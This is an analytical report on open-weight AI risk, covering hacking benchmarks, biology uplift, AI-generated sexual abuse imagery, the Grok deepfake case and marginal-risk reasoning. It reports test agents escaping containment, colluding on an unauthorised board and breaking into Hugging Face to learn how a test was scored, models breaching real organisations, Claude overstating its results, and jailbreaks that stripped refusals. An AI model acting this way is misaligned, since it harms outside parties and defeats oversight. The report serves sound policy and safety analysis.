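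Anthropic competes with Z.ai and campaigns for mandatory testing, so it has reasons to describe a free Chinese model as dangerous. But it also had a reason not to report that the model nearly matched its own, and Tom's Hardware says CAISI's September report reached a similar conclusion about exploits.

GLM-5.3 was further behind on long attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none, often finishing the early stages but failing to build on them. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 better than GLM-5.2 at recovering from setbacks, but K3 had no verified successes on the company's hardest set of open-ended targets. By then the best closed models had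 also improved. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, although the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

The US government estimates GLM-5.3's overall lag in hacking at around four months, according to The Straits Times, while Epoch AI estimates six to seven. Given these figures and the July results, four to seven months remains a reasonable estimate for hacking in general, though the lag may be shorter for particular skills.

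### What GLM-5.2 would agree to do

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested what GLM-5.2 could do and how often it refused. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The biology tasks were "dual-use", meaning the knowledge involved has both peaceful and harmful applications. GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in either subject. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, and the hacking comparison between the two models is therefore incomplete.

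CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But when CAISI asked it to develop exploits over many steps, without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused in ten tasks. The model may respond mainly to the purpose a user gives, as many models did in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. If so, an attacker could avoid many refusals by leaving the purpose out.

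GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It also left the model's safeguards in place, so the results show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompting alone, without altering its weights.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI summed up the comparison by saying "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", because risk depends on safeguards as well as ability. Whether GLM-5.2 is dangerous in biology also depends on what a person could do with its help.

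### From test scores to laboratory work

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Biology tests suggest uplift could be large. AISI reports that models now do better than experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory instructions and working out why an experiment failed. But laboratory work also takes steady hands, patience and practice.

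The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers assigned some to use AI models and the rest to use the internet without AI. The difference between the two groups' results measures uplift, or how much AI helps.

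About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the whole sequence, which was the trial's main outcome. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In a later analysis that pooled those tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

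The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is weak evidence about people who already have laboratory training, for whom a model might solve the one problem that was holding them up. It also doesn't show what newer models would do. However, Kimi K2.6, free to download since April 2026, scores slightly higher on Epoch's general index than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as the trial was ending. The results may therefore be a fair guide to what open-weight models offered beginners in early 2026, if general scores track usefulness in a laboratory. Assessing GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would require a new trial.

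Test scores are probably a better guide to harm in hacking, because a model can do much of the work itself and the tests often target real programs. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, given public information about two known flaws, combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

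These results came from researchers who knew what to ask for and could tell whether an exploit worked. A criminal would also have to get a victim to open a malicious page and then profit from the access without being caught. No comparable trial has measured how much a free model helps a beginner do all of that.

### Who can run the largest models

Even compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. Storing them would take eighteen 80-gigabyte processors, and processing a request would take further memory. CAISI ran the smaller GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, and Tom's Hardware writes that a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed would need enormous computing power to run at a workable speed.

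This stops casual users from running a leading model on a laptop, but a criminal group with some money can rent the same chips that CAISI did. People can also pay a hosting company for each request. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A customer who does this gives up privacy, so hardware limits secret use of leading models more than it limits use in general.

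The limit is also temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year of their release. If that holds for hacking, a home computer could run a model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. It may take longer, because Epoch's finding concerns general performance, and the open-weight models in AISI's study lagged furthest on long attacks.

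## Recorded harm from open and closed systems

The best-documented harm from downloaded models comes from image generators, many of which run on a home computer, rather than from the large language models that lead the benchmarks. People use these generators to make sexual pictures of children and of adults who never consented. Spies and criminals have misused closed language models, and in 2026 several of these models broke into other organisations' computers without being told to.

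If the least careful actors set the level of risk, most of this harm should trace back to developers, hosts and users who took little care. Checking this requires knowing which model someone used, and investigators often don't have that information. A fake picture may carry a record of the software that made it, but people can often remove that record, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026).

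### Sexual images from downloaded models

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and works to remove them. In the first half of 2026, its analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as meeting the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. The headline of the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) understates the increase because it compares half a year with a full year. The monthly rate in the first half of 2026 was about 2.8 times the 2025 rate.

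The number of videos rose even faster. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. It placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. The counts include only videos that analysts found and assessed, so some of the growth could come from a change in where they looked. AI material remains a small share of everything they handle.

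The charity's totals don't distinguish between models, but it describes open-source systems, its term for downloadable models, as offenders' "tool of choice". In December 2025 its analysts examined a dark-web forum that offered 202 custom models, some of which produced likenesses of children the analysts recognised as victims of earlier abuse. Other forums warn members against online services such as xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, because the provider might identify them, and a few ban anyone who tries to use such services.

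These warnings are good evidence that monitoring by a provider deters some offenders, and that downloaded models let the same people continue. They are weaker evidence about offenders in general, because people who gather on anonymous forums care more than most about anonymity, and someone who makes an image with a phone app may never visit one. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes companion websites that were much more public. These sites offered explicit conversations with simulated children and could generate criminal images alongside them. Members of the public reached them by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media.

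The harm falls on people who have nothing to do with AI. Offenders have trained models on pictures of a woman the charity calls Olivia. Her abuse ended when she was eight, and she is now in her twenties. Anyone with a copy of those models can keep making new pictures of her.

Other victims are schoolchildren whose classmates alter ordinary photographs. British under-18s can report sexual images of themselves to a confidential helpline, Report Remove. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed that at least some of the images were fake, and 420 in the first six months of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the images were illegal in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports. A child can't always tell whether someone used AI or an ordinary photo editor, so the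 figures don't show exactly how many reports involved AI.

Twenty girls aged 11 to 17 in Spain came forward in 2023 as victims of "nudify" apps, which turn a clothed photograph into a nude one. South Korea had a far larger wave in 2024, when Telegram groups circulated thousands of fakes of people at more than 200 schools, universities and military units. Over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers.

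Published accounts of these scandals rarely name a model, and the cases are hard to classify as open or closed. A teenager uses a nudify app as a hosted service with no safeguards, but its operator may have built it on a downloaded model. In that case, the original developer gave up control by publishing the weights, and the operator chose not to add protections.

### Fraud and malware

A scam email gives its reader no clue to which model wrote it, so fraud is even harder to assign. Much of the evidence about downloaded models consists of people discussing what they would like to do. The same goes for terrorism. WXXI News reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on Trump Tower. The claim may be a boast, and the word "uncensored" doesn't identify a model. (Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark recorded no use by terrorists.)

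Malware is sometimes easier to trace, because researchers can read the code and see which model it contacts. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025 that attackers had sent Ukrainian government bodies a program called LAMEHUG, which used Alibaba's open-weight language model Qwen2.5-Coder to write its commands. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence. In November 2025, Google's threat analysts wrote that LAMEHUG was the first malware they had seen query a language model in a live operation.

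LAMEHUG reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service rather than a private copy, so the host could have noticed the requests and cut them off even though the weights were public. The attackers seem to have given up privacy for convenience. A program that carried its own model would be harder to stop, but it would also be much larger, and a victim's machine might struggle to run it.

People can easily misread such discoveries. A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, which used the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Researchers at New York University then said that PromptLock was their own laboratory prototype. ESET had identified the model correctly, but no criminal had used the software against anyone.

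### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Grok is a closed model, so xAI could have filtered every request and picture.

Three organisations estimated the scale of explicit image generation on Grok. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that the French non-profit AI Forensics looked at posts that mentioned Grok. The New York Times (2026) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, each analysed the images that Grok had posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results to all 4.6 million.

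| Study | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire" |
| The New York Times | Nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 9 January | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |

CCDH's higher total doesn't contradict the lower one, because it covers more kinds of people and a longer period. With a sample of 20,000 pictures, the percentage has little sampling error. Classification is the larger source of doubt, because a picture can be sexualised without being illegal and because CCDH, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, used AI to help sort the images.

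The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH put it at 23,000, or 0.5% of the total, based on about 100 pictures in the sample. Another random sample could easily have given a figure anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also counted sexualised images, a wider category than illegal ones. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore overstates the finding when it cites "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. Because the category is wider, the estimate is also not directly comparable with the 4,500 images that the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts confirmed as illegal in 2025.

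Even allowing for large errors, the scale is very large. The New York Times reported that Grok produced more sexualised deepfakes in a few days than other websites held in their collections. Distribution probably contributed as much as the model did. Anyone on a very large social network could make a picture by typing a reply, and everyone else could see it.

The company's own statements support the view that its safeguards were weak. X admitted lapses in them on 2 January, according to *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026), an article in the Mexican newspaper Pulso SLP. In November X blamed malicious users who had deliberately broken its rules, and said that it now checks each request before Grok makes an image and each image afterwards. Every provider has malicious users, and the checks X describes are ordinary input and output filters that xAI could have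 applied from the start.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) reached much the same conclusion on 11 June, finding that the companies had launched the image tool without proper safeguards and that both X Corp. and xAI had broken Canada's privacy law for businesses. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that X was still in breach at that point and that xAI had accepted only some of the recommendations.

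Other authorities have moved more slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. By October it had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the law. A gap in the legislation prevented it from investigating pictures made in the separate Grok app. The European Commission's case was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that X had produced three annual reports on the risks of its service without mentioning Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Libnanews' *Grok* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. No court has ruled on their claims.

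The Grok case supports the claim that careless actors cause outsized harm, since other companies' filters didn't protect the people in these pictures. But it is weak evidence against open weights, because the model was closed and its owner didn't use the control this gave it. When X did act, on 14 January, it could restrict the feature for every user at once, although according to Engadget the separate app reportedly continued to undress people in images.

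### People misusing the leading closed models

Serious attackers have used the leading laboratories' products despite their stronger safeguards. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes a group it calls GTG-1002. The company had detected the group in mid-September and judged with high confidence that it worked for the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

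Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The evidence that they used Claude is about as strong as such evidence can be, because the requests went through Anthropic's servers. There is weaker evidence of who the attackers were, since it rests on the company's own judgement and Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces that would have let other investigators check it.

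GTG-1002, a state-backed group, could have run an open-weight model unseen on its own machines but chose a monitored service, which suggests that attackers don't always look for the weakest safeguards. It probably chose the service because it was better at hacking. Open-weight models lagged further behind in September 2025 than they do now, and a group that wants to get into a bank may accept some risk of discovery to use a better tool. As open-weight models catch up, attackers have less reason to accept that risk.

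Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude, its closed model, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for keeping it private. WXXI News reported that popular chatbots have also helped people plan mass violence and make fake sexual images of children, despite the companies' attempts to prevent it.

The evidence on biology concerns activity at a much earlier stage. The biological misuse of Claude that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 was far from producing a finished weapon, and some of the users may not have intended to make one. The corresponding evidence for open-weight models comes from demonstrations. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that a researcher at the non-profit CivAI told a Chinese model without its safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked about making poliovirus,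 and the model answered. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the refusals of Kimi K2.6, which then produced material on bioweapons and terrorist plots. Neither demonstration shows that anyone had used such a model to do harm.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Some cases of harm in 2026 involved no malicious user. While developers were testing AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running code, the agents attacked outside organisations.

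In the largest attack, between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

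Attribution is unusually strong in this case. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published separate findings in August. The harm was also a clear externality, because Hugging Face had no part in the test but still had to investigate a break-in.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model entered the systems of real organisations because tests dating back to April were wrongly configured. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

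Meta's case became public on 5 August. MacCarthy writes that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had made a mistake in setting it up. Customers had been able to use the model for almost four weeks by the time Meta told the public.

Although MacCarthy argues that open-weight models need the same government review as closed ones, he accepts that some of the most disturbing cases involved closed models. His open-weight example is milder. Security researchers reported that Kimi K3 left its test environment, but it didn't enter anyone else's system.

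These accidents are hard to attribute to the least careful companies. Anthropic, for example, had the top score for safety planning in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 review. A leading laboratory has the most capable agents, runs many of them at once and deliberately gives them hacking tasks, so a single wrong setting can do more damage there than at a company with weaker models. A developer can also be careful about refusing customers' dangerous requests but fail to isolate its own tests properly.

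Open weights would make accidents of this kind possible in many more places. Anyone who downloads a capable model can turn it into an agent and connect it to the internet, and few people who do this will have a security team. The 2026 cases happened at large companies partly because few others could yet run agents capable of breaking into a well-run organisation.

### Why private misuse is harder to see

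Closed models may account for most known cases partly because their owners can monitor their use and sometimes publish what they find. Private use of a downloaded model may leave no trace outside the user's machine.

Unequal detection rates could reverse the apparent comparison between hosted and downloaded models. If criminals misused hosted models 1,000 times in a year and providers detected and published 20% of the cases, the public would hear of 200. If criminals misused downloaded models 4,000 times and only 1% of the cases ever came to light, the public would hear of 40. Hosted models would then appear to be misused five times as often as downloaded ones, although they were actually misused a quarter as often.

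In general, the true number of cases is the known number divided by the share that comes to light. Nobody knows that share for downloaded models, and it must vary a great deal with the type of harm:

- Sexual images often come to light because offenders share them and victims report them, whichever model produced them. The Internet Watch Foundation still believes that much of the material lies beyond its view, on private devices and encrypted networks.
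- A company that suffers a break-in may notice it, but it will seldom learn whether the attacker had help from an AI model, still less which one.
- Someone who asks a private model about pathogens leaves no victim and no provider's log. Unless that person buys suspicious materials or talks about the plan, nobody else need ever find out.

Hidden misuse is therefore most likely in biology, and the lack of confirmed cases with downloaded models is weak evidence of how often it happens. The lack of a completed attack is stronger evidence, because an attack that killed or injured dozens of people would be very hard to miss. When the Belfer Center published its forecast in October 2026, the first major AI-enabled attack had not yet happened.

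Publicity distorts the comparison between closed models as well. Claude features in many of the known cases of misuse, but Anthropic also publishes unusually detailed reports of misuse. A provider that looks less carefully or doesn't publish its findings will appear safer. Grok's failure was easy to measure only because Grok posted the pictures publicly. Pulso SLP points out that nobody has a count of the pictures people requested in private chats.

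Providers also have an imperfect view of what their models do. Some of Anthropic's faulty tests dated from April, and the company disclosed the break-ins at the end of July. OpenAI, in effect, had to learn of its case from the victim, Hugging Face. But once OpenAI looked, it had the logs, and investigators could reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done. If a private individual had attacked Hugging Face using agents that ran on a downloaded model, Hugging Face would have seen the same intrusion but might never have learned who was behind it.

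### Which actors dominate, by type of harm

| Type of harm | Main source in the known cases | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Downloaded image models; Grok in January 2026 | Good on offenders' preferences, poor for individual images |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | Grok and nudify apps | Strong for Grok, usually poor for apps |
| Fraud | Unclear | Poor |
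| Espionage and extortion by hackers | Leading closed models | Strong on the model, weaker on the attacker |
| Early work towards biological weapons | One leading closed model | Strong on the model, unclear on intent |
| Attacks by agents without a malicious user | Leading laboratories | Strong |

The least careful actors cause most of the harm from AI-generated sexual images. Offenders chose downloaded models because nobody monitored their use, and Grok became a major source while its filters were weak. Since each image adds to the harm, Grok's popularity combined with its weak filters made it more harmful than an obscure website.

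Models from the leading laboratories account for most of the recorded attacks by agents. Detection bias probably explains only part of this, since Hugging Face would have noticed a comparable attack from any source. The models' ability seems to have mattered more than a general lack of care by the laboratories, although each case also involved a specific failure to contain a test.

Hacking by people is harder to judge. The largest confirmed cases involved leading closed models, but most date from 2025, when open models were less capable. Providers could also monitor their own customers far better than anyone could monitor people running models privately. Open models such as GLM-5.3 have since come close to the best closed models at some hacking tasks, and victims still have no reliable way to tell which model an attacker used.

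## How much risk an open release adds, and what it gives back

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the risk it adds to what people can already do with alternatives such as Photoshop, search engines and closed chatbots. Even a well-documented crime committed with a downloaded model doesn't show how much harm the release caused, because the offender might have used one of those alternatives instead. By January 2025, there was broad agreement that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

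### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the estimate into six steps. Many of the 25 researchers work at universities, and a few work for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. One of their two worked examples is fake sexual images of real people:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this case it is mostly individuals and online groups who alter photographs of celebrities or people they know.
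2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot based on older techniques had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. List the existing defences. Social networks can remove the pictures, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. People can fine-tune an open model to depict one particular person, and once someone shares the result, an amateur can use it. Several real cases had already caused harm.
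5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them spreading. But authorities and hosting sites can act against models tailored for abuse and against the pictures themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Older models will remain in circulation even if newer ones have better safeguards, and offenders can move to anonymous or encrypted platforms.

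Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here. They rate the added risk as low in their other example, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had programs that look for flaws by feeding software strange inputs, and defenders could run the same programs first. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the search with an open model.

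That rating dates from February 2024 and rests on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that improvements in models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Open models such as GLM-5.3 can now write working exploits, so the rating needs redoing.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. One showed that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. An incomplete study leaves open how much of the danger comes from the release, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

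### How small additions accumulate

How much risk a release adds also depends on what it is compared with. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues share Wallace and colleagues' concern that a series of releases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large increase in risk.

Suppose each new open model raises the total risk by 10%, and a developer may publish a model if it raises the risk by no more than 10%. Every release passes, but after ten releases the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times its starting level. A rule that instead capped the total risk at 20% above the starting level would block the second release, which would bring the total increase to 21%.

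*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging each open release against the previous one, which it calls a "slippery slope". It also points out that a closed model is a poor baseline for an open one, because the provider can later withdraw the closed model. The comparison then no longer holds, but the open model is still available.

The drawback of a fixed baseline is that it can block a model even when an equally dangerous one is already free to download, which prevents very little harm and still denies the public the model's benefits. Developers can use a fixed baseline to assess how much danger people face overall, and a comparison with existing models to assess what one decision would change. OpenAI used both before it published gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues suggest applying the strictest checks to open models that surpass the best closed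 ones, and periodically reviewing whether the accumulated risk calls for a lower threshold.

### When blocked users go elsewhere

Marginal risk also affects how much closed providers can achieve by tightening their own safeguards. In an invented case, 1,000 people try to misuse a closed service, which stops 95% of them, so 50 get through. Half of the 950 blocked users move to an open model that already has 100 malicious users. The open model is a quarter as effective, so four people using it do as much damage as one who gets through on the closed service. Counted in those successful users, total misuse is:

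50 + (475 + 100) ÷ 4 = 194

The provider then raises its block rate to 99%. Only 10 people get through, and half of the 990 blocked users move to the open model:

10 + (495 + 100) ÷ 4 = 159

Misuse of the closed service has fallen by 80%, but total misuse has fallen by only 18%.

The overall improvement looks small mainly because the open model already accounted for 144 of the original 194. The extra displacement is a smaller part of the reason. The stricter filter blocks 40 more people, and 20 of them move to the open model, where they do as much damage as five successful users of the closed service. The filter therefore keeps seven-eighths of its benefit.

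| Assumption changed | Misuse at 95% blocked | Misuse at 99% blocked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 194 | 159 | 18% |
| No blocked user moves | 75 | 35 | 53% |
| Every blocked user moves | 313 | 283 | 10% |
| Open model is as effective as the closed one | 625 | 605 | 3% |

The quality of the open model matters most. As it approaches that of the closed model, better filters on the closed service achieve less. Making the open model half as effective, perhaps by leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training data, would cut the original total by 37%, about twice as much as the stricter filter does.

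The same figures show how much marginal risk depends on the baseline. If blocked users would otherwise have given up, publishing the open model adds 144 units of misuse. If they would have used an older open model that was a fifth as effective, publishing the new one adds only 29.

Nobody has measured what share of blocked users switch to open models. The forum warnings found by the Internet Watch Foundation suggest that some offenders do, whereas the GTG-1002 hackers used a monitored service, probably because it was better. The example also treats all users alike, although someone who can get past a 99% filter is probably more skilled than average, and it ignores the honest users whom a stricter filter blocks.

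### Benefits to people who use open models

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six-step method does not provide a way to weigh risks against benefits. Some of the benefits of open release are hard to get any other way.

Researchers who want to know how a model reaches its answers need to see its internal signals, which a programming interface doesn't normally show. They also need models that stay the same, but closed developers regularly retire old models, and nobody can repeat an experiment on them after that. Closed models' refusals can also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Much of the evidence on tampering also comes from open models, because studies such as TamperBench had to alter the weights they were testing. But weights alone aren't enough for some research.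 Tracing a model's bias to its source, for example, requires the training data, which few developers publish.

Running an open model in-house keeps records private, which benefits any organisation that can't send them to another company. It also protects against losing access to the model. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by cutting off both models for all its customers. Neither the government nor the developer could have cut off customers who already had a copy of an open model.

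Open models are also cheap, because the user pays only for computing. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices, and leading models now cost hundreds of millions. Anyone who downloads an open model avoids the expense of training one, including small firms and criminals.

Cheap models should increase competition among companies that build AI products. Kapoor and colleagues expect less effect on competition in chips and computing, which a few firms dominate. They add that developers of open models may struggle to keep up over time because they usually can't see how people use their models, so they miss feedback that closed developers collect.

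The argument about power covers more than prices, because the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model will discuss. This control matters more as people come to rely on chatbots for information. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the essayist Scott Alexander argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open. He fears that people will otherwise depend on a few companies and their increasingly restrictive rules.

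Open models may also make society less dependent on any single system. If many products use one closed model, a flaw in it affects them all. Kapoor and colleagues think customised open models would vary more in their behaviour. Tse and colleagues see the same danger in open models, because many products may share one free base model and nobody can make them all install a fix. Having several good base models probably matters more for this risk than whether they are open.

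These benefits need the same marginal test as the risks. A model slightly better than the last free one adds little danger and contributes little to research or competition. A restricted release can also preserve some benefits. Vetted researchers can study weights that the public can't download, but this doesn't help a small business that wants cheap, private AI.

### Hugging Face and the closed models that refused

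The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known case of an open model helping a defender. The company had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the records to closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept the attackers' data and the company's compromised credentials in-house. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

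GLM-5.2 was less capable than the best closed models at the time, but it was useful because it did not refuse the work and Hugging Face could run it privately. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has a commercial interest in this account. However, OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, confirms that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two security teams made contact.

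A closed provider could have supplied some of the same help. Anthropic gives a group of vetted defenders access to Mythos 5, which has far fewer safeguards than the public version. Security Point Break (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that about 200 organisations in this programme used an earlier closed model, Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. That is a much larger defensive result than one investigation.

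But such access has to be in place before an attack, and the defender must still send sensitive data to another company. The provider or the government can also cut off this access. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest when the June 2026 restrictions did so for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready to run in-house. It adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

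The incident quickly became part of the political dispute. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, claimed Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, though Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort.

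### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

On 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, technology companies led by Microsoft published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, with OpenAI among the later ones. The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that a wide community can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. It adds that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders may not be able to detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

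Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later. He agreed that open models widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. But he rejected the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. The balance differs by type of harm, and neither side is right about every type.

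In hacking, the risk from an open release depends largely on timing. A software company can use a model to search its own code, fix the flaws it finds and send the fixes to every customer, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has left open. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had months to make repairs before any open model came close to it. Publishing a comparable model ends that head start for everyone at once, including companies that are slow to install updates. Those companies may have very little time, since in Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into exploits before users had received them.

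Once such a model is public, though, defenders who lack access to a better closed one need it as much as attackers do. The letter therefore makes a persuasive case for using models that are already available, but Amodei's doubts matter more when a developer is deciding whether to publish the next one.

In biology, defence takes much longer. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. He writes that defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. The letter doesn't address this, because its argument concerns defence in cybersecurity. Giving every hospital the same model would help only a little, since a vaccine also needs trials, factories and people to deliver it.

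The long delay in defence is better established than the threat itself. The 2025 trial with novices found no clear benefit from the AI models of the time, and Amodei's warning concerns models that may be considerably more capable. Governments can also prepare without waiting for anyone's model, for example by screening DNA orders and stockpiling medical supplies. However, Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well such measures would work against attacks that involve AI.

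Alexander is less worried than Amodei about biology. He notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would alarm governments into acting before a very large one became possible. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the small one might never come. Even if it did come, a government could then stop new releases but could not recall the model the attacker had used.

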